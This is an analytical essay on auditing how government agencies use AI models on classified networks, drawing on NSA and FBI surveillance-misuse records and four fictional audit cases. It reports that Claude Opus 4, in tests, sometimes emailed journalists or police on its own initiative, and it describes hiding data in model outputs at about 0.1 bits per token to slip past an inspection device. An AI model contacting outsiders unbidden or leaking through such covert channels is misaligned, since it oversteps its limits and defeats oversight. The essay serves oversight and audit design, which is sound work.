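Every answer from an AI model takes computing time, which provides a second measure of how much the model is used. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 2,000 tokens per second for each chip in a large cluster. At that rate, one chip produces 7.2 million tokens an hour.

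Suppose an agency's analysts send 15,000 requests a day to a model on a server with eight AI chips. The log shows that the model writes an average of 24,000 tokens per request, including what it writes while planning and running its searches. That makes 360 million tokens a day, which should take 50 chip-hours. The hosting firm's own meter shows 80 chip-hours of use.

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
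| Busy time on the host's meter | 80 |
| Software tests and maintenance that the agency can document | 10 |
| Time needed for the tokens in the log | 50 |
| Unexplained | 20 |

Twenty chip-hours would be enough for 144 million tokens, or 6,000 average requests. This gives the auditor a reason to look for a tool that uses the model without logging its requests.

The estimate is rough because a model's speed varies with the length of the documents it reads and the number of requests it handles at once. At 1,600 tokens per second, the logged work would take 62.5 chip-hours, leaving a gap of 7.5, enough for only 1,800 requests. At 2,400 tokens per second, the gap would be about 28 chip-hours, enough for 10,200 requests. Something is missing from the log in all three cases, but the auditor can't tell how much. To narrow the range, the auditor could run a typical set of tasks on the agency's own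 server and time them.

Measuring computing time can expose an unlogged system that many people use, but even a good measurement will miss small-scale misuse. If the auditor can estimate the 50 chip-hours to within 5 percent, the margin of error is 2.5 chip-hours, enough to hide 750 requests a day. An analyst who once asks an unlogged copy of the tool to profile a neighbor uses about 12 seconds of one chip's time.

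Database records allow a more precise comparison. Suppose the AI log contains 600,000 search entries for one day, while the databases' records show 603,500 searches from the model's account. The auditor can match the entries one by one and identify the time and search term of each of the 3,500 searches missing from the AI log.

This method might have exposed the participants filter years earlier, because the database's own log could have recorded the filter's searches. But it would miss questions about messages the model has already retrieved, so an agency needs to reconcile both computing time and database searches.

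The second measure has to be independent of the first. If the host calculates its bill from the agency's log, the bill will always match the log. If one administrator manages both the AI tool and the databases, that person can remove an entry from both records. Different people should keep the two records, and the auditor should get each record directly from the person who keeps it.

None of these checks establishes why someone used the model. An analyst could enter a real case number, write a plausible reason and have the approved model search for a former spouse. The chain would be intact, the attestation valid and the computing time fully explained. To discover the misuse, someone would still have to compare the request with the case file and question the analyst.

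### What researchers have built so far

Most of the recent research on verifying AI use concerns treaties, under which rival governments would check each other's data centers. Baker and colleagues reviewed existing research and interviewed 18 experts to identify six ways to do these checks. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data traveling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

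Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually trust such checks. They say that someone could probably get around the technical ones today, and that many of these have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. They consider the methods that rely on people more ready to use, although how well those work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Cankaya and colleagues have proposed a device for checking a data center's traffic, though much work remains. It would sit on every cable between the data center and the outside world, fingerprint everything that passed and send only the fingerprints to the inspector, while the operator kept the data. The inspector could later pick a fingerprint and ask for the matching data, which would go to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspector.

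The inspector would not need to check everything. In the researchers' example, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who has misreported one record in 1,000. The same calculation applies to a random sample of prompts, but in this case the operator can't quietly leave a record out of the pool, because the cable has already carried it past the device.

The secure facility could also look for false log entries by rerunning the model on the recorded prompts. A model can produce exactly the same answer twice on the same type of hardware with the same settings, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work that achieves this in a large commercial-grade system. If an analyst had replaced a reporter's name in a logged prompt with a smuggler's, the model would probably give a different answer from the one in the log.

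The researchers have simulated the device in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100,000. They point out that others have built similar components that work at full speed, and estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to produce a demonstration.

They also describe a significant weakness. An operator could hide information in tiny variations in the model's answers, at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produced 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a large AI model in less than three days. This would be a serious problem under a treaty, but it matters less in an audit of analysts, who have easier ways to misuse a model.

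The design assumes that inspectors can monitor the building and make sure that no other cable or radio link leaves it. Foreign inspectors would struggle to arrange that, and no agency would admit an AI company's engineers on those terms. A cleared inspector general is more likely to be given access. Because the inspector receives only fingerprints, the agency could also let a less trusted outsider hold the fingerprints.

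Scale is a bigger obstacle to using this research for classified AI. Baker and colleagues focus on work that occupies thousands of chips for months, because developing a leading model takes that much. The agency in the reconciliation example needs only eight chips to serve all its analysts. Inspectors could detect a hidden data center from its power supply or satellite images, but those methods would not find one extra server in a locked room. To find that server, auditors would need purchase records, an inventory of AI chips and employees willing to report what they know.

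### Assessors inside AI companies

Outside specialists already examine AI companies, and their access grew in late 2026. They have mainly examined the models, not the customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm claims about what models can do and how well their safeguards work. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes an early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed whether AI agents that the companies use internally might act against their developers' intentions.

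The companies have had considerable control over the results. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR disclosed this at the top of its report, which helps readers judge the findings but doesn't make them independent.

The newer arrangements give assessors more freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the METR staff's reports. In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although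 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This access probably doesn't extend to what agencies do with the models on classified networks. Anthropic's own employees cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so METR's staff would not see them with the same access. OpenAI may have employees with security clearances who can see some classified use, but a company cannot share classified information with an assessor unless the government agrees. Even an assessor with a clearance would need the government's permission to look at a particular program.

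Assessors could still test what a company says about its safeguards. OpenAI's claim that it can verify the Pentagon's compliance depends on classifiers, and an assessor could test an identical copy on an unclassified network. The assessor would submit invented requests, such as one to profile the owners of 40,000 phones from purchased location records, and count how many the classifiers flagged. The assessor could also follow an invented alert through the company to see who received it, whether that person had a clearance and how long the company took to respond. If the alert never reached anyone with authority to act, the safeguard would be of little use, however accurate the classifiers were.

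Such tests would still rely on the company to supply the same software that it installs for the Pentagon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, based on how much auditors must take on trust. The best current practice reaches the first level. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, with especially strict requirements for defense.

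The Pentagon could follow that advice by requiring two audits in each classified AI contract. The first would check whether the company's safeguards work as described, and the embedded assessors could do most of it without a clearance. In the second, a cleared inspector general would use attestation to confirm that the same safeguards run on the classified network, and would compare the agency's log with the host's records.

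## Deliberate misuse, insider reports and penalties

Even with a complete, independently checked log, an auditor may not be able to tell whether an analyst looked someone up for a case or out of jealousy. Most known surveillance violations were mistakes, but several deliberate ones were discovered only because the person responsible admitted them.

### Twelve cases at the NSA

In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse of the agency's surveillance systems since the start of 2003. Eight involved a spouse or a current or former lover.

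| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Time until discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee admitted it, or it emerged from a polygraph test | 5 | From under a year to seven years, where known | Four left before any discipline, and one received a reprimand and a 10-day suspension |
| Audit of the logs | 4 | Four days in one case, the same year in the others | Penalties ranged from a written reprimand to loss of rank, pay and access |
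| Complaint | 1 | About five years | Resigned |
| NSA compliance office | 1 | About a year or less | Resigned |
| Not stated | 1 | Unknown | Resigned |

An audit caught one service member four days after he searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access to the system. By contrast, a civilian employee who looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004 kept it secret until 2011, when he was about to take a polygraph test. Another man had the agency collect calls from nine women's phone numbers between about 1998 and 2003. Investigators learned of it only after a woman he was sleeping with, also a US government employee, told a colleague she suspected he was listening to her calls.

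But all four cases that audits uncovered were searches of data the agency already held. In five other cases, employees ordered new surveillance of someone's communications, and the inspector general did not credit an audit with finding any of them. The NSA's current checks might have stopped some of those five, because a colleague must read the analyst's reason before the agency targets anyone under Section 702.

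The true number of cases is probably higher than 12, since some employees must have kept quiet. Auditors of AI use also can't count on confessions, because most people with a secret-level clearance never take the polygraph tests that the NSA gives its staff.

Seven of the nine civilians resigned or retired before their agencies could discipline them. The three service members, who could not resign at will, all lost rank, pay or access. Officials referred at least six cases to the Justice Department, but the inspector general reported no prosecutions. In two other cases, the records did not show whether anyone had made a referral.

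"Intentional" misuse was not always malicious. One service member searched a country's phone numbers to help him learn its language. A woman who had the agency collect her boyfriend's calls said she routinely entered the numbers of foreigners she met socially, to make sure they weren't "shady characters". Both acted deliberately, but they may not have thought they were doing anything seriously wrong.

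Similar cases have occurred since. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* cites congressional testimony about an analyst who looked up two people from an online dating service, and two analysts who looked up a possible tenant for a property they owned. The privacy board's 2023 study still found relatively few violations at the NSA, most of which the agency discovered itself.

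Software could easily flag some of these searches. An agency already has its employees' home numbers and the names of their spouses, and people with clearances must report many of their close foreign contacts. Software could compare each person an analyst looks up with that analyst's own file and send any match to an auditor. It would miss a new acquaintance or an unreported affair.

### Unapproved searches at the NSA

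The NSA's inspector general also examined searches for Americans between 19 January and 19 March 2019, and finished the report in September 2021. POGO, a watchdog group that wants changes to Section 702, obtained a declassified copy through a lawsuit. Analysts had used search terms that the agency's lawyers had not approved. One analyst reported running unapproved searches every day for several weeks, and an auditor found another analyst searching outside the approved dates. The NSA redacted the number of violations, so outsiders can't judge how common they were.

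The NSA lacked a reliable way to block unapproved searches before they ran. ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022) reported that the tools had failed to stop automatic searches on terms the agency knew belonged to Americans. Defense One (2019) had reported the inspector general's warning about the missing control two years earlier, and the NSA had identified the risk even before that. The inspector general made 13 recommendations, and the agency had dealt with seven by the end of January 2022. POGO found that the rest now appear to be closed.

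A block of this kind can stop both careless and dishonest analysts, but it protects only people the software recognizes. When the civilian employee searched for his girlfriend's number in 2004, he also tried his own home number. The system blocked the search for his own number because it belonged to an American, but it ran the search on his girlfriend, who was a foreigner.

### Reporting misuse from inside

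Only one of the 12 NSA cases began with a complaint. Someone who looks up a former partner usually does it alone, so colleagues have little to report. Insiders are more likely to expose a practice that many people know about, such as a tool that a whole office uses without logging its searches.

An employee who discovers classified misuse can't lawfully give the details to a journalist or an uncleared lawyer. The employee can go to a supervisor, the agency's lawyers, an inspector general or, by a set procedure, the congressional intelligence committees. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 covers "urgent concerns", which include serious violations of law in intelligence activities. An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint seems credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the committees. If the inspector general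 rejects the complaint, the employee can still approach the committees, but must generally notify the agency first and follow its instructions for contacting them securely.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not ban retaliation. A presidential directive in 2012 and a law in 2014 prohibited agencies from punishing intelligence employees for lawful reports, including by revoking their clearances. The 2018 law that renewed Section 702 extended these protections to contractors.

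These protections depend heavily on officials inside the government. Intelligence employees generally can't sue over retaliation the way many other workers can, so they rely on agency heads and on inspectors general, whom the president can dismiss. The Intelligence Oversight Board can't help much either, because it has "no enforcement or sanction authority", as its parent body, the President's Intelligence Advisory Board (PIAB), acknowledges.

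An agency head can also hold up a complaint. In August 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it to Congress within seven days, because Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity under his authority. Congress received it in late September, after the dispute had become public, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Lawyers could also object that a complaint about a combat unit's use of AI does not concern an intelligence activity under the Director's authority.

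People use the official channels. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the intelligence community's inspector general, IC OIG (2026), recorded 1,177 new contacts and 318 complaints, although many probably had nothing to do with surveillance. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) substantiated a case of retaliation against a whistleblower that year. The case shows that an investigation can vindicate an employee, but also that the ban on retaliation did not prevent it.

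A breach of usage terms can be legal, so it may not qualify as an urgent concern. A contract between an AI company and an agency could therefore allow staff on both sides to report suspected breaches to a named official in the inspector general's office, and forbid retaliation against anyone who does.

### Models that refuse or flag requests

AI may also reduce the number of people who could report misuse. A project to build profiles of 40,000 Americans might once have needed 200 analysts, any of whom could have objected. If a model does most of the work, five people might be enough. This is probably the best argument for having the model refuse some requests, since it would replace employees who could have refused on grounds of conscience.

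A refusal also prevents harm that an audit would only find afterward. Even the four-day audit at the NSA came after the service member had run his searches. And a refusal can help an auditor tell a mistake from deliberate misuse. Suppose a model declines to search for an American because the analyst has given no facts about that person. An analyst who made a mistake will probably supply the facts or drop the request. One who relabels the person as a foreigner and tries again has left good evidence of intent.

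The case against refusals is that a model often lacks the context to judge a request. An analyst with a proper reason to look up a senator's aide may not be able to put the most sensitive facts in the prompt. As with automated screening, even a low error rate could produce thousands of mistakes a year, and each wrong refusal would interrupt legitimate work. The Pentagon's argument that a supplier should not set the limits also applies, but it is much weaker when the request is illegal or the agency has agreed to the limit.

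Flagging a request lets the work continue while a person checks it, so a false alarm is less disruptive. But someone has to read the flags, and by then the analyst may already have seen private information. A supervisor who ordered the misuse could also ignore a flag, so at least some flags should go straight to the inspector general.

A model should not choose who receives its reports. In tests Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed journalists or law enforcement when it found apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing and had been told to act boldly. On a classified network, such an email could expose secrets or ruin an innocent analyst's career, and a foreign spy might be able to trigger one by planting a false document.

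A reasonable compromise is for the model to refuse only a short list of clear violations that the agency and company agreed on in advance, and to flag doubtful requests. As a step between flagging and refusing, it could ask the analyst for a missing fact before continuing. For combat systems, the agency may prefer that the model only flag requests and never refuse them, because a wrong refusal could lead to deaths.

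### The FBI's penalties

After members of Congress asked what consequences, if any, staff had faced for improper queries, the FBI introduced a scale of penalties in June 2023. Suspected intentional or reckless misconduct, such as searching for information about a romantic interest, goes to the Inspection Division, which investigates employees. In other cases, an FBI assistant director consults the Bureau's lawyers and then decides whether the employee was negligent.

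| Negligent incidents within 24 months | Consequence |
|---|---|
| One | The employee loses access to FISA data until they repeat their training and an FBI lawyer counsels them individually. |
| Two | The employee must also attend a National Security Division review and get a lawyer's approval for every query for between two weeks and a year. |
| Three | The employee loses access while an assistant director reviews their record and decides whether to restore it or refer them for possible recklessness. |

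The 2024 law weakened the second step. Lawyers now approve every U.S. person query anyway, so the extra requirement affects only an employee's searches on foreigners.

In July 2024 the FBI added possible consequences for people who approve improper queries. This gives approvers a reason to read each request carefully, which merely requiring their signature did not. It also gives nervous approvers a reason to refuse proper requests, because no one faces a penalty under these rules when a search isn't run.

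By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The FBI found negligence in six and referred one other employee to the Inspection Division, because that employee may have deliberately avoided getting approval for searches about members of the media. Five of the six negligent employees had not applied the query standard thoughtfully. Some had run searches that their training specifically warned against. All six temporarily lost access, and none had a second negligent incident.

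The sixth was the employee who mislabeled a search on an American to avoid writing a reason. The FBI treated this as negligence, perhaps because the search itself was justified, although the employee had apparently chosen the wrong label on purpose. An agency that records deliberate evasion as negligence will undercount intentional misuse. For AI, it would be better to record separately whether the use had a proper purpose and whether the person knowingly avoided a control.

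The inspector general thinks the penalties probably improved compliance but could not measure by how much. Since October 2023, the FBI has also considered FISA compliance in its assessments of field office leaders, which can affect their bonuses and promotions. The inspector general could not tell whether this had any direct effect.

Laperruque (2025) of CDT, a critic of warrantless searches, told Congress that the FBI's internal rules of 2021 and early 2022 had been "woefully inadequate" and that some of the worst known queries came after them. The penalties came later, so this testimony is better evidence that new rules alone were not enough than that penalties failed.

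FBI lawyers and other witnesses also heard that staff feared the penalties. Some employees called the consequences "FISA jail", and several witnesses complained that decisions could take months. The FBI has since created a faster process for people with a few typing errors. A finding of negligence was very unlikely, but staff had a realistic chance of facing an inquiry. In the year after the 2024 law, reviewers rejected between 1.3 and 1.4 percent of labeled U.S. person queries. At that rate, if errors were spread evenly, someone who ran 50 such queries would have about a 50 percent chance of at least one violation, which could lead to an inquiry.

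### Why the number of queries fell

FBI searches for Americans fell by more than 99 percent in three years, during which the Bureau changed many things at once.

| Year to the end of November | U.S. person queries | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data off by default, and approval for large batch jobs |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Mandatory yearly training |
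| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties, and approval for all batch jobs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A lawyer's approval and a Justice Department audit for every labeled query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Revised training |

The 2021 figure makes the fall look bigger than it was. In the first half of that year, one user ran several huge batch jobs on possible American victims of Russian attempts to break into critical infrastructure. The total would have fallen when that work ended, even without reforms. But the fall is still over 99 percent if measured from 2020 to 2024.

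Nobody has formally analyzed the cause. The first drop closely followed the changed default and batch approvals, which probably explain much of it. They can't easily explain the further 90 percent drop between 2023 and 2024.

A drop in improper searches can't account for most of the later decline either. CDT estimated that the FBI ran more than 8,000 improper searches in 2022. If that estimate is about right, eliminating all of them would have left over 110,000, far more than the 5,518 in 2024. So most of the searches that disappeared after 2022 would probably have passed a review. Many may still have been unnecessary, since a search can meet the query standard and contribute nothing to a case.

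A decline in threats does not seem to explain the drop. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 4,684 search terms for Americans in 2022 and 7,845 in 2024. ODNI attributes most of the increase between 2023 and 2024 to the NSA's work on terrorism and cyberattacks. These agencies do different work from the FBI, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the cause lay within the FBI.

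Witnesses suggested to the inspector general three reasons agents might be reluctant to run queries: the paperwork, "audit fatigue" from answering reviewers' questions, and fear of discipline. They added that many queries return nothing, so an agent may decide a search isn't worth the trouble. This evidence is weak because it is secondhand. No one who ran queries admitted to being reluctant, although people may not want to tell an inspector general that they avoid part of their job.

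Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board took seriously the risk that agents were missing threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) called this notable for a board that has historically focused on misuse. In April 2024, the FISA Court saw the decline more favorably, as evidence that FBI searches had become less intrusive, and the two views could both be right.

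Staff may also have shifted some searches to methods that nobody counted, such as using the participants filter until February 2025 or reading through messages by hand. The filter was not new, so it could explain a decline only if staff began to use it more, and the records needed to check that are missing.

Sensitive queries, which concern politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. This rise is hard to reconcile with a general fear of discipline, since these searches attract the most scrutiny. The FBI told the privacy board's staff that the likely reasons were operational need and greater familiarity with the rules, but it had not formally studied the question. The rise alone is not proof of abuse, because a search to find out whether foreign hackers had targeted a senator would count as sensitive. But it is large enough that overseers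 should know how many searches fell into each category and why.

Searches run in batch jobs also rose, from 673 to 3,486, as did searches solely for evidence of a crime, from 114 to 1,081. The FBI said it ran most of its crime-only searches in batches and had more evidence to produce for court cases in 2025. This may account for part of the overall increase that year.

### What an AI auditor should measure

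After an agency introduces penalties for AI misuse, use of the model may also fall. An auditor needs more than the number of requests to find out why.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Analysts stopped improper or unnecessary uses | Total use falls, but analysts still run nearly all the searches their cases need. |
| A default changed | Use drops on the day of the change, among most users at once. |
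| Paperwork or audit fatigue | Analysts abandon more request forms, especially long ones, and use falls most where auditors ask the most questions. |
| Fear of discipline | Use drops in an office soon after a colleague loses access, including uses that reviewers would have approved. |
| Work moved to uncounted tools | Analysts open more documents by hand or use other databases more, or computing time stays level while logged use falls. |

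Searches that analysts never ran are the hardest thing to measure. Auditors could give experienced analysts 200 case files from before the penalties and 200 from after, without the search logs, and ask which searches each case needed. Suppose they identify 300 in each set. If the original analysts ran 270 of the 300 before the penalties and 180 after, the agency is losing useful work. If they ran 270 both times while total use fell by half, most of the lost use was probably unnecessary.

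The agency should also avoid the FBI's habit of changing several things at once. It could introduce penalties in ten randomly chosen offices three months before the others, then compare the two groups. Staff would probably answer questions about fear more frankly in an anonymous survey than in interviews with investigators.

All of this requires records from before the change. When the privacy board's staff asked how the 2021 default had affected the FBI's searches on foreigners, the Bureau could not say, because it had shut down an important system and lost the staff who could have reconstructed the data.

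## Trying the audit on four cases of misuse

The four cases below are fictional and set in the same imaginary agency, whose 5,000 employees send an AI model 2 million prompts a year on a classified network. Each case covers the controls in the order of an audit: the rule, the log, default settings and approvals, the review, the reviewers, outside checks, and finally penalties and insider reports. A control can prevent the misuse, detect it afterward or miss it.

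### An analyst looks up a former partner

An analyst uses 20 prompts over a year to get everything the agency holds on a former partner. In each prompt, the analyst cites a real case number and requests something ordinary, such as a summary of recent messages from one address.

The rule plainly forbids this, but similar rules did not stop the NSA employees who looked up lovers. The log records all 20 prompts, though nothing in it marks them as personal. Keeping databases off by default doesn't help either, because the analyst can switch on the one that holds the messages.

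Requiring a lawyer's approval might prevent the misuse if the former partner is American, since the analyst would have to invent facts to justify the search. But the analyst could label the partner a foreigner, and the FBI's failures to mark searches about Americans show how easily a wrong label bypasses approval. If the partner really is foreign, no lawyer sees the request.

Random review is weak here. A sample of 2,000 prompts, which takes about 67 hours to read at two minutes each, has a 2 percent chance of including one of the 20 improper prompts. If auditors read everything from 250 randomly chosen users, they have a 5 percent chance of picking this analyst. But 250 average users send 100,000 prompts a year, which would take 3,300 hours to read. A random sample of 100,000 prompts would take just as long and have a 64 percent chance of including at least one improper prompt.

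Reading a user's whole record still has one advantage, which is that it can reveal a pattern. An auditor who sees 20 requests about the same person, none of which contributed to a case, will probably ask why, but would probably pass any one of them seen alone with a valid case number. The 2 and 64 percent are therefore upper limits on the chance of catching the analyst.

A targeted rule does much better. Software could check whether anyone the model looks up appears in the user's personnel file, which lists spouses, housemates, emergency contacts and reported foreign contacts. Suppose 60 percent of former partners appear in these files, and the software also flags 100 proper prompts a year. Auditors would have a 60 percent chance of receiving an alert about this analyst, and they could check every alert in about 20 hours a year, at ten minutes each.

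A second rule could flag anyone who looks up the same person three times in a month when none of that user's cases mentions the person. If it caught half of the lookups of former partners that the first rule missed, the chance of detection with both rules would rise to 80 percent. It might also produce 2,000 false alarms, which would take another 330 hours to review, and an analyst could evade it by adding the partner's name to a case file.

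These detection rates are assumptions. Before relying on the first rule, the agency could survey 200 employees anonymously about whether their own files mention their most recent former partner. It could also run the check before the model answers and hold any match for an auditor. That would prevent some misuse and interrupt only about 100 proper requests a year.

Reviewers need time more than independence in this case, because no senior official has a reason to protect the analyst. Reconciliation would miss the misuse, since every search is in the log. The AI company would probably miss it too, even if it could read the prompts, because it doesn't know whom the analyst used to date. Penalties may deter some people, but the record can't show how many. Only one of the 12 intentional NSA cases began with a complaint, so the agency shouldn't expect a colleague to report this one.

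### An office profiles protesters

A foreign government's social media accounts promote a series of protests at American ports. An office of 12 analysts concludes that a search on anyone who attended is reasonably likely to produce foreign intelligence, and the office's lawyer agrees in a classified memo. The analysts then use a model to profile 6,000 protesters from purchased location records and intercepted messages.

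Parts of this have happened without AI. The Brennan Center's summary of the privacy board's 2023 study lists "tens of thousands" of baseless FBI searches related to civil unrest in one year, and batch searches on 1,600 Americans who had flown through an airport. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool it could use on Americans.

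A vague rule would fail to catch this case, because the office sincerely believes it is complying. A rule requiring a fact about each person might also fail, since the analysts could cite attendance at a protest that foreign accounts had promoted. A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret. If the software stopped the model after 1,000 Americans per investigation, the office would have to open six investigations, which an auditor could notice. No surveillance agency is known to have tested such a limit, so its effect here is a matter of judgment.

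The log would be complete and accurate, and the office's own lawyer would approve everything. Restrictive defaults would not prevent the profiling because they don't stop searches that staff wrongly believe are allowed, as the FISA Court observed about the FBI.

The chance that a random sample includes the project depends on how the analysts enter their requests. If they send one prompt per protester, a sample of 2,000 prompts will contain about six of them and has a better than 99 percent chance of containing at least one. If they give an agent the whole list in a single prompt, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. Auditors should therefore read every request that affects many Americans, as the National Security Division does with the FBI's batch jobs.

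But a reviewer who finds the record and accepts the memo will still pass all 6,000 profiles. In the surveillance cases, the Division rejected the FBI's searches on protesters because it read the query standard more strictly than the FBI did. By contrast, the Brennan Center suggests that the Justice Department accepted the FBI's second filter tool, and a judge objected to it.

This case therefore needs lawyers outside the agency who can read its legal opinions and reach their own conclusions. They also need a deadline. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) notes that poor communication between the FBI and the Division substantially delayed reports of violations to the court.

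A judge could also decide whether to allow a search before it happens. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues for a warrant requirement partly because a judge would simply refuse a weak application, so agents would no longer need to fear discipline. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether the American had been in contact with a target. By the government's figures, that check would cut applications by 62 to 98 percent. For the 7,413 searches the FBI reported in 2025, that would leave about 150 to 2,800 applications. However, a requirement limited to Section 702 data would not cover the purchased location records.

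Reconciliation would find nothing wrong. An AI company's classifier might flag 6,000 similar profiles, but that would help only if someone at the company could see the alert. Penalties would not deter people who think they are obeying the law, but one of the 12 analysts might object and report the project. A report seems more likely here than in the former partner's case because more people know what is happening, although the surveillance record contains little direct evidence either way.

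### An agent runs searches that nobody logs

An analyst asks an AI agent to find out who finances a foreign ransomware group, which is a proper task. But a recent software update gave the agent a tool that looks up everyone who has written to a suspect. The log records that the agent used the tool, but not the searches the tool ran. On the first day the tool runs 36 searches, 11 of them on Americans about whom the agency has no specific facts.

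The rule covers these searches, but no person knows that they have broken it, so by definition the log doesn't include them. If the analyst has switched on only the message database, the default keeps the agent out of travel and location records but doesn't stop it from searching the messages.

The database can enforce a requirement to stop for a lawyer's approval before searching for an American more reliably than the agent's own programs can, because it can reject any search that arrives without an approval number, whichever tool sent it. A new tool may bypass the agent's programs, as the participants filter bypassed the FBI's prompts for approval. The database would still have to recognize that a term belongs to an American, so the requirement would probably prevent only some of the 11 searches.

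Reviewing more records doesn't help. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board note that every FBI query about a U.S. person now gets three reviews, one beforehand and two afterward. But a search that the system doesn't record as a query isn't reviewed at all. Even auditors who read all 2 million prompts would see only a reasonable question about ransomware.

Reviewers have a better chance of discovering the gap if they use the tool themselves. Testing every update with invented data should reveal it before analysts use the new version. The Division's lawyers discovered the participants filter by watching staff use it, which is evidence that direct contact works. Testing every update should also find gaps sooner than waiting for an occasional visit, although that is a judgment.

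Comparing the log with the databases' own records should also detect the searches. Even if the model ran 40,000 searches a day across the agency, the databases would record 36 that the log lacks, and software could list them that night. Measuring computing time would not detect so few searches. The databases' records would also preserve the 36 search terms, so auditors could judge each search, which the Division could not do for past uses of the filter.

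Auditors who find one such tool should look for others. Just Security warned that tools like the participants filter might exist elsewhere, and Savage and Barnes (2026) soon reported in the *New York Times* that the FISA Court had objected to several of them.

Penalizing the analyst would be unfair and would not fix the software. Holding the manager who approved the update responsible would make more sense. An insider is unlikely to report the searches unless an engineer happens to notice them.

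### Senior officials order political targeting

Six weeks before an election, the agency's deputy head tells three analysts to use a model to compile damaging material on 15 candidates. The deputy opens a restricted counterintelligence case to justify the work, orders the log's administrator to leave that case out of the auditors' copy of the log, and replaces the chief auditor with an ally.

Most of the verdicts here are judgment calls, because the public record of Section 702 contains no proven case like this. It does contain improper searches for politicians by ordinary staff. Axios' *FBI improperly searched U.S. senator's name in database, court finds* (2023) describes an FBI analyst's overly broad searches for a U.S. senator and a state senator in June 2022. Overseers found those searches, but nobody was trying to hide them from the auditors.

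Surveillance law makes such an order harder to carry out with data collected under Section 702, which doesn't allow comprehensive monitoring of any American. For that reason, the privacy board unanimously called Section 702 a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent" in 2014. A model that analyzes purchased records doesn't have the same limitation, since an agency can buy data on Americans directly.

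The rule would not stop officials who have decided to break it. Sending hourly fingerprints of the log to an outsider would expose later changes, but not entries that were left out. Defaults would not matter, and the deputy would approve the searches.

The 2024 law bars political appointees from approving the FBI's sensitive queries and batch jobs, to keep politics out of approvals. But the FBI told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that its Director was its only political appointee. Dan Bongino was not a career FBI employee when he became Deputy Director, but the Bureau appointed him to a career executive post, so he could approve searches on politicians. A ban based on job classifications would not reliably stop the deputy in this case.

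The same law requires the FBI to promptly notify congressional leaders, and the member concerned, when it searches for information about a member of Congress. The Director can withhold the notice if it would impede an investigation. The deputy's agency could claim that exception, and candidates who are not in Congress would get no notice. A duty to publish findings is also easy to evade. Baratta reported, for example, that the government missed the statutory deadline for declassifying the March 2026 opinion.

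Internal reviewers would miss the targeting because their log is incomplete and they work for the deputy's ally. An inspector general could investigate, but the president can dismiss them. If another agency runs one of the databases and keeps its own records, comparing those records with the log might reveal searches from a case that officially doesn't exist. This check works only if someone the deputy can't command receives both the log and the other agency's records.

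The AI company is a weak safeguard. A model could refuse to compile damaging material on a candidate, but *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A company might also stop cooperating. In 2024, two communications providers privately warned that they would stop complying with Section 702 if the law lapsed, according to Nextgov/FCW. But they were reacting to a public legal deadline, whereas an AI company would first have to learn about a secret order.

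Penalties would not deter officials who control the disciplinary process, though they might fear prosecution after they leave office. An insider's report is the best chance of detection. Five people know enough to be suspicious: the three analysts, the log's administrator and the former chief auditor. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of reporting the misuse, the chance that at least one would do so would be 67 percent. If the model let one analyst do the work of three, only three people would know enough, and the chance would fall to 49 percent. The true figures could be much lower, because the same fear of retaliation could silence everyone.

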